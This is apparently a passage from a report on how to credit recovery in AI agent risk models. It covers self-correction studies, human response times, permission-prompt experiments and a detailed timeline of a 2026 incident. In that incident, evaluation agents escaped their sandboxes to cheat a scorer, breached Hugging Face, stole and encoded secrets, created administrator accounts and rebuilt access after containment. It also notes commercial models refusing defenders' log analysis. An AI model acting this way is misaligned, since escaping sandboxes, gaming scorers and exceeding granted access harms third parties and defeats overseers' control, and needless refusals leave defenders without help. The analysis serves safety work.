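| Deleted the orders table | The table as of the last backup | Missing orders since then |
| Changed the prices | The old prices | Invoices already sent with the wrong ones |
| Booked a hotel by mistake | The money, less any fee | The fee |
| Emailed the customer list | Nothing | The disclosure |

Few systems try to reverse their effects on the outside world. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory or state. That count includes systems that only correct a stored fact or repair a half-finished task. Mechanisms for reversing a completed payment or deletion were even rarer.

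Holding an action in an outbox is often the only remedy, but it counts as prevention rather than recovery. If Atomix discards an email before it leaves, no disclosure has occurred, so the benefit enters the calculation as a lower frequency of disclosures. The protection ends once the action is released. Mohammadi and colleagues note that if a task requires two irreversible messages and the second fails after the first has been sent, Atomix can only record what happened and report it to the operator.

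## When can an AI agent's self-correction be credited?

Someone has to start a rollback, and the agent that made the mistake may be the first to notice that something is wrong. If the agent undoes the mistake without human help, a risk model can count this as recovery. Researchers have measured correction rates from about 19 percent for a small model to 66 percent for a stronger one. These figures cover accidental errors and depend heavily on which errors the researchers counted.

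### Noticing, locating and repairing

Suppose the company's agent enters some wrong prices while merging customer records. To correct this by itself, it has to notice that something is wrong, work out which prices it changed, and put the old ones back without damaging anything else. If it notices 70 percent of its errors, works out what it changed in 90 percent of the cases it notices, and safely restores the old values in 60 percent of the cases it works out, it corrects 38 percent of its errors. Testing only one of these abilities would give a much higher figure.

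Repairing an error seems to be harder than finding it. *ParaRecover* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run several tools in parallel, tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The models were fairly good at finding errors but had trouble writing a precise and efficient new plan.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, found something similar. Their agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each square. In 319 runs where an agent had entered a wrong value, the team had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over from that point. They checked up to three of the squares that still needed the right value. A note giving the correct value for the bad square raised the share of checked squares that ended up right by about 12 percentage points. A note that only pointed out the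 wrong entry had no clear effect.

The agent that deleted Lemkin's database also noticed its error but failed to repair it. Vanlightly describes a second case from the same month, in which the coding agent Gemini CLI deleted a user's files and could not recover them.

### Feedback and reflection

An agent may learn of an error from a failed test or an error message, or it may only reread its own work. Early research found a large difference in results between the two. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and try again, up to twice. GPT-3.5 solved 75.9 percent of 1,319 school mathematics problems on the first attempt. Its score rose to 84.3 percent when the researchers used the answer key to stop it as soon as it was right, but fell to 74.7 percent when it had to decide whether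 to change its answer without the key. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-4's score rose from 95.5 percent to 97.5 percent with the key and fell to 89.0 percent without it.

Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

These models are old, and later work trained models to correct themselves better. Kumar and colleagues' SCoRe (2024) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Sinha, Arun and colleagues explain in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that such training aims to make a model correct its earlier mistakes instead of adding more. They cite a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues for methods in which a model checks its own answers without extra training.

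A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know the right answer, or because it doesn't use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. The blind spot is

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's own answer})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{same error from the user})}.$$

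A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate is lower for its own errors than for the user's. For example, a model that recovers from 60 percent of the user's errors and 21 percent of its own has a blind spot of 65 percent. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 percent, so the models often already contained the knowledge needed to correct their errors.

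Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes this to their training data, which contain many examples of someone making an error and fixing it, while ordinary training data contain almost none. So the poor results of 2023 are a bad guide to current reasoning models. However, Tsui inserted the errors, so the figures do not measure how often any model corrects itself in use.

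### How often agents recover during a run

To credit self-correction, researchers have to find errors that agents make on their own. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,259 runs in which agents used websites, documents and spreadsheets. Two AI models marked the errors, and three researchers checked each one. An error counted as corrected if the agent removed it or found a way around it before the run ended. The agents corrected 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52 percent.

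| Model and tasks | Runs | Errors | Corrected | Errors left per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop and browser | 304 | 588 | 268 (46%) | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop and browser | 339 | 343 | 226 (66%) | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop and browser | 343 | 271 | 165 (61%) | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, websites | 273 | 201 | 66 (33%) | 0.49 |

The last column, calculated from the researchers' counts, matters most for risk. Kimi K2.5 corrected a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer uncorrected, because it made fewer errors. The GPT-5 runs came without screenshots, so the researchers had less evidence of recovery and may have underestimated GPT-5's recovery rate.

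Agents that corrected only some of their errors in a task completed it no more often than agents that corrected none. Agents completed 60 percent of the tasks in which they corrected every error, 21 percent of those in which they corrected none, and 18 percent of those in which they corrected only some.

Smaller models do worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B recovered from about 19 percent of its erroneous steps on tasks with many tool calls. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* reports a 95 percent recovery rate from a study of about 4,000 errors by eight models, but this rate applies only to tasks the agents passed. An agent that passes a task has usually dealt with its errors, so the rate is a poor guide to the chance that an agent will recover from an error it has just made. The company's examples of errors, such as a command that doesn't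 exist, also tend to produce an error message.

Many other errors produce no message. Pakhomov and colleagues drew their cases from 1,350 grid-filling runs, of which the agents declared 1,074 finished. In 393 of those 1,074 runs, or 37 percent, the grid still held a wrong value that the system had confirmed as set. Even Duan and colleagues' count leaves out errors that both the AI models and the researchers missed, and an agent would probably have missed many of those too.

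A successful repair may not last. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) gave agents tasks they had previously failed. When an ordinary agent repaired a mistake, the repair held at the next encounter with the same task 52 percent of the time, and through a third encounter 43 percent of the time. An agent that recorded lessons from its mistakes did better, at 77 and 67 percent. Even so, a risk model that returns an agent to normal work after a repair should not assume that the agent's error rate is now lower.

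### When errors stay in the context

An agent's context is the text its model reads before each action, including the agent's own earlier actions. Language models learn to predict what text is likely to come next, so when the context contains many mistakes, another mistake can be likely. This would make the recovery rate fall the longer a failure lasts, even if every error were equally hard to fix at the start.

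Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task. Each turn, a model looked up a word's number in a list and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if the model had added correctly to the previous total, even a wrong one, so old errors could not lower the score just by carrying forward. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose, even in models with over 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the history had no errors. Asking models to check their answers only partly solved the problem.

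Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, but this doesn't hold for reasoning models in general. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem and a failed solution, usually from another model, and told them to check the solution before writing their own. The table shows results on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

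| Model | Correct without a draft | Correct with one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% |

The strongest models lost little accuracy, and almost none on ten problems from the 2024 competition, while the weaker ones lost a lot. In further tests, accuracy usually stayed well below the clean-start level even when the models were told in the prompt that the draft was wrong.

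The two experiments may have produced conflicting results for Qwen3 because they present different kinds of error. In the running-total task, the model had a new addition to do each turn and never needed an explanation of its old answers. In the competition task, the wrong draft was an attempt at the same problem the model had to solve. An agent stuck on a failed repair is closer to the competition task.

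Deleting the history helped in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, and Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) partly supports it as a remedy. Letta, which develops agents, had five models take over tasks that a weaker one had failed. They did worst when they saw all of its actions, better with a summary, and best when they saw only the state it had left behind. But even then they did worse than from a clean start. Success averaged 26 percent from a clean start and 11 percent in the recovery test, though Letta doesn't say whether the 26 percent covers only the tasks the weaker model had failed. If it doesn't, some of the drop may be because the tasks in the recovery test were harder.

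*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small models tend to repeat a call that has just failed, and that the wording of the failed call causes this more than the error message does. Deleting the history removes that wording, but it can also remove the useful diagnosis in the error message.

Agents do even worse when the history looks clean but the damage remains. When Pakhomov and colleagues changed the record to show the right value but left the wrong one in the grid, the share of squares that ended up right fell from 50 to 44 percent. A truthful note beside the error raised that share to 66 percent, compared with 51 percent for a note with no information. In a separate test with everyday apps, task completion was 28 percent after a false report that a database change had succeeded and 45 percent after a true report that it had failed. A rollback that resets an agent's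 conversation but not the live database could create the same mismatch.

Earlier errors aren't always harmful. In Duan and colleagues' runs, agents that had corrected an error later corrected 76 percent of errors of the same type, but only 48 percent of errors of other types. This doesn't contradict the other experiments, because the agents had already fixed the earlier errors, and the repeated errors may have been of a type that is easy to correct.

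### From a benchmark to a transition probability

Benchmarks usually report how many tasks an agent gets right. A recovery transition needs the probability of correction given that an error has occurred. With the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by 8.4 points, but only 24.1 percent of its answers were wrong to begin with. It therefore corrected $8.4/24.1$, or 35 percent, of its errors. (Errors it fixed before its first answer stay out of this calculation, to avoid double counting.)

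The analyst also needs to know how many steps the agent takes to correct an error. Suppose the company does 100 runs, inserts one wrong price into a test copy of its database in each, and follows each run for three steps.

| Step | Errors still present in active runs | Corrected | Runs that end uncorrected | Chance of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 0.20 |
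| 3 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 0.10 |

The probability that an error survives all three steps depends on why the runs ended. If a time limit on the test stopped them at random, the errors in those runs are censored, and the survival probability is $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.576$. If the agent ended them by declaring the task finished, it would never have corrected those errors, and the survival probability is $68/100$, or 0.68. Pakhomov and colleagues' 393 wrongly finished runs suggest that the second case is common.

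Assuming a constant correction rate would be a serious mistake here, as it was for power outages. On the desktop and browser tasks, Duan and colleagues found that agents corrected 55 percent of errors. Half of the corrections they could time took two steps or fewer, a median that excludes the errors agents did not correct. About 27 percent of all errors were therefore corrected within two steps. At that rate, only 4 percent would remain after twenty steps, but 45 percent were still uncorrected when the runs ended, although some corrections took as many as 78 steps.

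To find out how the rate changes as a failure persists, researchers can start the agent at different points in the same failure. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) does this with wrong solutions to math problems. It cuts them off at every 10 percent of their length, from 10 to 90 percent, and has the model continue 32 times from each point. The same design would work for an agent's actions if the testers also restored the database to its state at each point.

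### Corrections that break correct work

An agent that reviews its work may also "correct" something that was right. Let $e$ be the share of runs with an error before review, $c$ the chance that the agent corrects an error, and $b$ the chance that it breaks a correct result. The share with an error afterwards is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)\,b.$$

In the company's test, $c$ was 0.32 when the agent itself ended the runs. Suppose the company also runs the agent on 400 correct sets of prices and it introduces errors into 8, so that $b$ is 0.02. If 5 percent of real runs contain an error before review, the share with an error after review is $0.05 \times 0.68 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.053$. Review therefore raises the share from 5 percent to 5.3 percent, even though the agent corrects nearly a third of its errors. Review would lower the share only if $b$ were below about 0.017.

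False corrections are a particular risk for reliable agents, which have few errors to fix and a lot of correct work to spoil. GPT-4's accuracy, for example, fell from 95.5 to 89.0 percent after self-correction. In the six-state model, false corrections belong in the transition from normal work to an unnoticed deviation, where they raise the frequency of failure.

The rate of false corrections can also change as an agent gains experience. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested five recent Claude models on work that users had submitted. Without saved notes, the models claimed to find flaws in at most 4 percent of sound arguments. With notes from earlier conversations in which users had asked for rigor, the figure reached 65 percent for Sonnet 5 and 46 percent for Opus 4.8. Notes from users who had wanted empathy had the opposite effect, raising the share of incorrect mathematical solutions that Opus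 4.7 missed from 16 to 22 percent. The models were judging other people's work rather than their own, and a false alarm does not always lead to a harmful change. Still, a company that measured $b$ with a fresh agent could not rely on the result after the agent had accumulated months of notes.

### When the error and the check share a cause

Whatever caused an error may also prevent the agent from correcting it. An agent that thinks prices are in dollars when they are in euros will check its changes against that belief and find nothing wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem.

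Tsui's results on natural errors suggest that this problem is large. When Tsui showed models errors they had made and left uncorrected, but presented the errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4 to 11 percent. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. A second copy of the same model would probably add little as a checker.

Repeated reviews by the same agent should therefore get less credit than independent reviews. Suppose an agent's review catches 60 percent of careless slips but no misreadings of its instructions, and misreadings make up 30 percent of its errors. One review catches 42 percent of all errors. Three independent reviews that each caught 42 percent would together catch 80 percent. Three reviews by this agent catch 66 percent at best, and further reviews cannot raise the total above 70 percent.

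Self-correction is harder to credit when the deviation is deliberate. An agent that changes prices to meet a sales target, knowing that the company has forbidden it, has no error to correct from its own point of view. None of these experiments measured recovery from deliberate deviations, so they can't justify any credit for it. This matters even if such deviations are rare. Suppose they make up 1 percent of all deviations but half of the expected harm. If self-correction prevented 55 percent of the harm from accidental errors and none of the harm from deliberate deviations, it would reduce the total harm by only about 28 percent.

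Outside checks can help with accidental errors, as the answer key did for GPT-3.5. Pakhomov and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which correction accuracy was 79 percent with a correct hint, 46 percent with an empty hint and 36 percent with no hint. But someone has to know the answer to give a correct hint. The note that Pakhomov and colleagues used also gave the right value, and it came from the user, which may have given it more weight. If a check reports only that something is wrong, the agent still has to find the correction itself.

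Duan and colleagues built a monitor to predict which errors an agent won't fix, based on up to five recent steps. In a test on 238 errors, it identified between 59 and 75 percent of those that went uncorrected, depending on the agent's model. They did not test whether intervening when the monitor flagged an error improved the outcome.

An outside check is much less useful if the agent controls it. An agent that writes the tests for its own price changes will probably build the same misreading into them, and one that deviates on purpose could delete the tests. The company could instead have the database raise an alert whenever a price changes by more than 20 percent. The agent would then not have to notice an accidental error unaided, and the analyst could credit it with the correction rate measured after such alerts. If the deviation is deliberate, the analyst can credit the alert only if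 it reaches someone else who can stop the agent and restore the prices.

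## When can human intervention be credited?

An alert about an agent's price changes helps only if someone reads it, understands it and stops the agent in time. An analyst can therefore credit human intervention only when the whole response, measured from the agent's mistake, is likely to fit within the time window. The incidents of 2026 justify little credit. In the best-documented one, OpenAI began shutting down an evaluation eight and a half days after its agents first extracted secrets from another company's servers.

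### From the mistake to the stop

A human response has six parts. Something has to produce a signal, such as an alert or a customer's complaint. A person has to notice the signal, work out what is wrong, and get permission to act. The stop then has to take effect, and someone has to clean up what the agent left behind. If these take times $D_1$ to $D_6$, then

$$T_{\text{contain}} = D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + D_5, \qquad T_{\text{recover}} = T_{\text{contain}} + D_6.$$

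The first sum applies to a harm that only a running agent can cause, such as emailing the customer list. The second applies if the harm can still occur until someone restores the data.

Suppose the company's agent copies the customer list into its working folder. An alert goes off after 10 minutes, and an engineer opens it 20 minutes later. The engineer needs 25 minutes to understand it and 15 to reach a manager who can approve a shutdown. Disabling the agent's login takes one minute, but commands already in progress run for another four. The agent therefore stops 75 minutes after copying the list. If it sends the list at the rate used earlier, 0.5 per hour, the chance that it is stopped before sending it is $e^{-0.5 \times 1.25}$, or 0.54.

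An analyst who counted only the minute it takes to disable the login would put the chance of success at 0.99. Disabling the login faster would hardly help this company, but letting the engineer act without the manager would raise the chance to 0.61.

Studies of automated cars measure how long drivers take to resume control at the car's request, which is typically a matter of seconds. These take-over times start at the request, so they exclude the time the system needs to detect a problem. The driver is also already at the controls and needs nobody's permission to act. Take-over times might therefore be a fair guide to how fast an alert operator reacts to a clear alarm, but not to how long an engineer needs to diagnose an agent's mistake.

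### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well AI models can exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct internet access. The agents escaped through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied their software packages, and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

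Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The time of the agents' last action comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

| Date and time (UTC) | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the evaluation, but they advise that it need not stop | Developer detection |
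| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents control Artifactory and takes it offline | Temporary containment by the developer |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory | Containment fails |
| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server reveals secrets to an agent | Harm to the victim |
| July 13, 14:14 | The agents take their last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access | Victim containment |
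| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | Victim disclosure |
| July 19, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI reveals new activity in its own systems | Developer detection |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation | Developer containment |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face attack and informs the company | Developer identifies the source |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its role | Developer disclosure |

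Hugging Face detected and contained the breach before OpenAI contacted it (Help Net Security, *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*, 2026). It contained the breach about 58 hours after the first secrets leaked. OpenAI alerted it almost six days after the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face. A model of the harm to Hugging Face should therefore give OpenAI's shutdown no credit, although the shutdown may have prevented later harm elsewhere.

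Even Hugging Face's response can't be fully credited with ending the attack. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons it could not determine, and activity then declined. Recorded actions fell from 7,677 on July 11 to 3,892 the next day, according to noze. Some agents therefore stopped before anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack. An analyst who counted every ended run as a successful intervention would overstate what people had done.

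Hugging Face's disclosure helped OpenAI recognize its own role in the breach. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on another service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

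### Harm while people respond

OpenAI began the shutdown five hours and 34 minutes after the July 19 alert. That is less than 3 percent of the time between the first leak at Hugging Face and the start of the shutdown, so an analyst who measured the delay from the alert would miss nearly all of it.

The agents also kept working during those hours. Within two hours and 40 minutes of the alert, they were reading 956 secrets, including passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud systems. Within four hours, they had full control of a machine outside their container. They created a new administrator account 49 minutes before the shutdown began. OpenAI reports that its staff deleted the account about eight hours after it was created.

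The times from the earlier attack show why a single intervention probability can't cover every harm. The table measures time from when Hugging Face's server first revealed secrets.

| What the agents did | Time since the first leak |
|---|---|
| Shared Hugging Face credentials with other agents | 26 minutes |
| Ran their first command on a Hugging Face server | 11.5 hours |
| Took a key to the company's private network | 15.7 hours |
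| Moved a private 731 MB dataset into OpenAI's systems | 36.8 hours |
| Copied Hugging Face's source code | 44.2 hours |

If someone had stopped all the agents after one hour, the credentials would already have spread, but no agent would have run a command on Hugging Face's servers. Stopping them after 24 hours would have been too late to protect the network key but early enough to protect the source code. This assumes that the agents would have stayed stopped and would otherwise have kept to the same schedule.

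OpenAI has since set itself faster targets. Its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging concerning activity. OpenAI expects staff paged about a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Together, these targets allow an hour, plus the time it takes to detect the activity and for the pause to take effect. That would still be too slow to stop the agents from sharing the first credentials.

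The rule to pause when in doubt could still justify more credit than a faster alert alone, because it limits the time for diagnosis and authorization if staff follow it. Without the rule, a team that can't decide may let an agent run for days. However, OpenAI's figures are goals, and an analyst would need records of actual responses before using them as delays in a model.

### When people see the problem and don't stop it

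OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to intervene. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board and getting internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On June 27, responders to an alert found that agents in an ExploitGym evaluation were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

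The diagnosis in June was good enough to justify a stop, so more detection would not have fixed this failure. OpenAI calculates that its new monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, the team would have had time to prevent it. But the estimate benefits from hindsight, and nobody can know whether the team would have responded by stopping the evaluation.

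Suppose a monitor raises the alarm in time in 90 percent of cases, and the people who receive it decide to stop the agent in 60 percent of those. Human intervention then succeeds in at most 54 percent of cases. Improving the monitor to 100 percent would raise this limit only to 60 percent.

When OpenAI did intervene on July 5, the effect was brief. The company took the compromised Artifactory offline, rebuilt it and blocked the paths the agents had used. The rebuilt service came online early on July 6, and the evaluations resumed the next day. Agents reached the internet again less than 47 hours after the rebuild. In the six-state model, the system moved from containment back to an unnoticed deviation. Analysts who estimated recovery using only data through July 5 would count the intervention as a success.

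At Hugging Face, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but according to noze, the alerts weren't given the priority they needed, so nobody put them together in time. When the company later tried to analyze the attackers' actions with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A response drill in which the usual tools worked could easily have led to an underestimate of the time needed for diagnosis.

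### Why the incidents don't yield a curve

At least one other incident went unnoticed for longer. An OpenAI agent opened files in a Medicare portal on June 18, and OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later. In July, Anthropic disclosed breaches dating back to April that occurred during its own evaluations. The time between those breaches and their disclosure isn't necessarily the time Anthropic took to detect or contain them.

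Pooling these intervals to fit a nonrecovery curve would be a mistake, because they measure different things and come only from incidents that someone eventually discovered. An intrusion that nobody has found yet may have the longest delay, but it can't appear in the data.

The Hugging Face attack also counts as one event for this purpose, even though about 700 agents took part. The agents shared tools and information, and the same monitoring gaps hid all of them. Treating them as 700 observations would make the curve look far more certain than it is.

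Even with three comparable, independent incidents, we would know little about response times. If all three responses took more than a day, the true chance of responding within a day could still be as high as 63 percent at 95 percent confidence, because $(1-0.63)^3$ is about 0.05. OpenAI and Hugging Face have also changed their alert systems since July, so a curve fitted to their old response times might not describe their new ones.

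### Approving commands

People can also intervene before an agent acts, by approving or refusing its commands. This is prevention rather than recovery, like holding an email in an outbox, but these decisions provide better data on human attention than the incidents do.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work in a test environment. At one point in each session, the experimenters replaced an ordinary permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

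This decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. An analyst who tested reviewers only on their first few prompts would credit them with more than three times their later catch rate.

The testers were not protecting their own code, so they may have been less careful than real users. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic published the results in support of replacing most of these prompts with auto mode, so an independent replication would be useful, though the gap between the testers and auto mode is large enough that modest biases would not reverse it.

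For a risk model, the most useful result may be how much the mistakes of people and the automated check overlapped. People refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, or about 5 percent. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16. Commands that got past the check may also have looked more harmless to people. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone.

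Some users never see the permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, started in a mode that skips permission checks. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions and people refused 13.6 percent of those they saw, they would stop about 10 percent of all dangerous commands. Rules that approve whole classes of commands in advance would lower that share further.

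In ordinary use, people approved 97 percent of the permission prompts they saw, but this figure doesn't measure how well they catch mistakes. Suppose an agent asks permission for 10,000 commands, 10 of which are dangerous. A user who refuses 300 commands has an approval rate of 97 percent whether those 300 include all 10 dangerous commands or none.

Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they seem to engage more with a single larger decision. But they may have rejected many of them because they wanted a different design, not because they saw a danger. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense if reviewers get a few important decisions and enough time for each. A company could insert dangerous test changes to measure how many its reviewers catch.

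### How often people interrupt

Interrupting an agent is closer to recovery than approving its actions, because the agent is already working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions between people and agents. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code automatically approved all actions in about 20 percent of sessions. More experienced users gave the agent more freedom but did not intervene much more often.

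Experienced users may have learned which tasks are safe to leave alone, or they may have become complacent. The number of interruptions isn't enough to tell which, because it doesn't include the mistakes that users should have interrupted but didn't.

Suppose a company records 100 interruptions in 1,000 runs. In 60 of the interruptions, the user only wanted something done differently, and another 25 were false alarms. The other 15 were responses to real deviations, and the user stopped 9 of those before any harm. A later audit finds 20 more deviations that nobody interrupted. The intervention rate is 10 percent, but people averted harm in 9 of 35 deviations, or 26 percent. If users became more particular about style and interrupted twice as often, the intervention rate would rise to 20 percent, but they would not prevent any more harm.

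Figures on human help with long tasks have a similar limitation. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that over half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. This figure doesn't show how often tasks with human help succeeded, because it leaves out the tasks that failed. Help may also mean supplying a missing file or choosing between two designs, neither of which shows that a person could stop a harmful action in time.

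The successes already include this help, so an analyst who starts from the success rate should not credit it again.

### Nights and weekends

Three of the alerts that OpenAI describes, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, came on weekends. The agents also spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Nobody has shown that staffing caused the delays, but Hugging Face later changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

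An agent can work at all hours, so tests of the response during office hours may cover only a small part of its running time. Suppose the company's staff work 40 of the 168 hours in a week. During those hours, containment takes the 75 minutes in the earlier example, and at other times it takes six hours. If deviations are equally likely at any hour, the chance of stopping the agent before it sends the customer list is

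$$\frac{40}{168}\,e^{-0.5 \times 1.25} + \frac{128}{168}\,e^{-0.5 \times 6} \approx 0.17.$$

The company could come closer to the daytime figure of 0.54 by paying for round-the-clock cover, or by letting the agent handle customer data only while someone is on duty. Automatically pausing the agent when nobody answers an alert would also help, and OpenAI is building such a system for its evaluations.

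Staffing also affects several parts of the response at once. At 3 a.m., the engineer may take longer to wake up, may know less about the system than the daytime team and may not be able to reach a manager. An analyst who measured these delays separately and combined them as if they were independent would underestimate how often responses are very slow. Nuclear analysts face the same problem when one crew must carry out several actions in succession.

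### Stopping hundreds of agents

A team that can stop one agent may not be able to stop several hundred. METR found that, of the tens of thousands of agents launched in OpenAI's experiments, about 1,200 used the unauthorized message board and about 700 joined the attack.

The delay grows if a person must examine each alert. Suppose a company runs 700 agents around the clock, each agent triggers one alert a day and each alert takes 15 minutes to examine. Seven people on duty at all times can examine 672 alerts a day, so the backlog grows by 28 a day. A new alert waits about an hour after one day and seven hours after a week. The response time measured with a single agent no longer applies, even though the staff work as fast as before.

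One command that stops a whole group would avoid this queue, and OpenAI is developing tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent or task type. But the command has to reach every agent. If it reached each of 700 agents with an independent probability of 99 percent, seven would still be running on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be less than one in 1,000. According to OpenAI, staff had reported by July 23 that all work with the family of research models that drove the attack had ended, but they later found another version and shut it down on July 29. If a stop works only when an agent complies with it, the analyst also has to include the chance that it won't comply.

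After agents have stopped, other agents can still use what they left behind. On July 19, agents based on a different model found Artifactory signing key material that earlier agents had left in storage. They used it to create a new administrator credential and regain control of the service. To contain the activity, OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages.

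Hugging Face faced a similar problem. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the intruder rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path. The agents had also hidden much of what they stole by encoding it. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials it found that way, an agent could have used one of the others to get back in. The containment clock should therefore keep running until the last agent has stopped and the stolen credentials no longer work.

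## What evidence would justify a recovery rate for an AI system?

A recovery rate should be based on records of failures that measure time from the mistake itself and include failures nobody caught before they did harm. Few such records exist for AI agents. A company can produce some by deliberately inserting faults, but even a modest claim requires a long run of successes in these drills.

### What to record for each failure

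Suppose the company's agent mistakes a supplier's euro prices for dollars and enters the wrong figures in the live database. The table lists the minimum the company would have to record for an analyst to use the event.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Start | Tuesday, 3 p.m., from the database log |
| Detection | Wednesday, 9:20 a.m., a customer's complaint |
| Containment | Wednesday, 9:50 a.m., staff disable the agent's login |
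| Restoration | Wednesday, 11:30 a.m., the website shows the right prices |
| Cause | The agent misread the currency |
| System version | Model, instructions, tools, permissions and backup software |
| Did harm come first? | Yes, the first customer paid a wrong price on Tuesday at 4:40 p.m. |

Recovery took 20.5 hours. Counting only from the complaint would give 2 hours and 10 minutes and omit nearly nine-tenths of the delay.

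American nuclear plants already report many of these details. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require them to report how each component failed, how the plant discovered the failure, and the component's manufacturer and model number. When a failure disables important safety equipment, the plant must also report the time from discovery until the equipment returned to service. A similar rule for AI agents would need to measure time from an earlier point, because much of the delay may come before discovery.

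The record also needs a clear definition of restoration. When a tornado cut offsite power to the three Browns Ferry reactors in Alabama in April 2011, power could have reached a safety bus after 16 minutes, according to Johnson and Ma. It took 7,414 minutes, or more than five days. The shorter figure is an engineering judgement about what staff could have done, and nonrecovery curves use this kind of figure. Using it can be reasonable because a plant whose generators are working may have no reason to hurry. But a company that records how fast it could have restored a database should label the entry as a judgement and include the actual time next to it.

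Johnson and Ma mark each restoration time as known, estimated or unknown. For an AI agent, it will often be uncertain when the failure began. If the prices were right in Friday's 6 p.m. backup, and someone found them wrong at 9 a.m. on Monday and fixed them by 10 a.m., recovery took between 1 and 64 hours. The analyst should use that whole range, because recording one hour would assume that the agent made its mistake just as someone looked.

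### Failures nobody noticed

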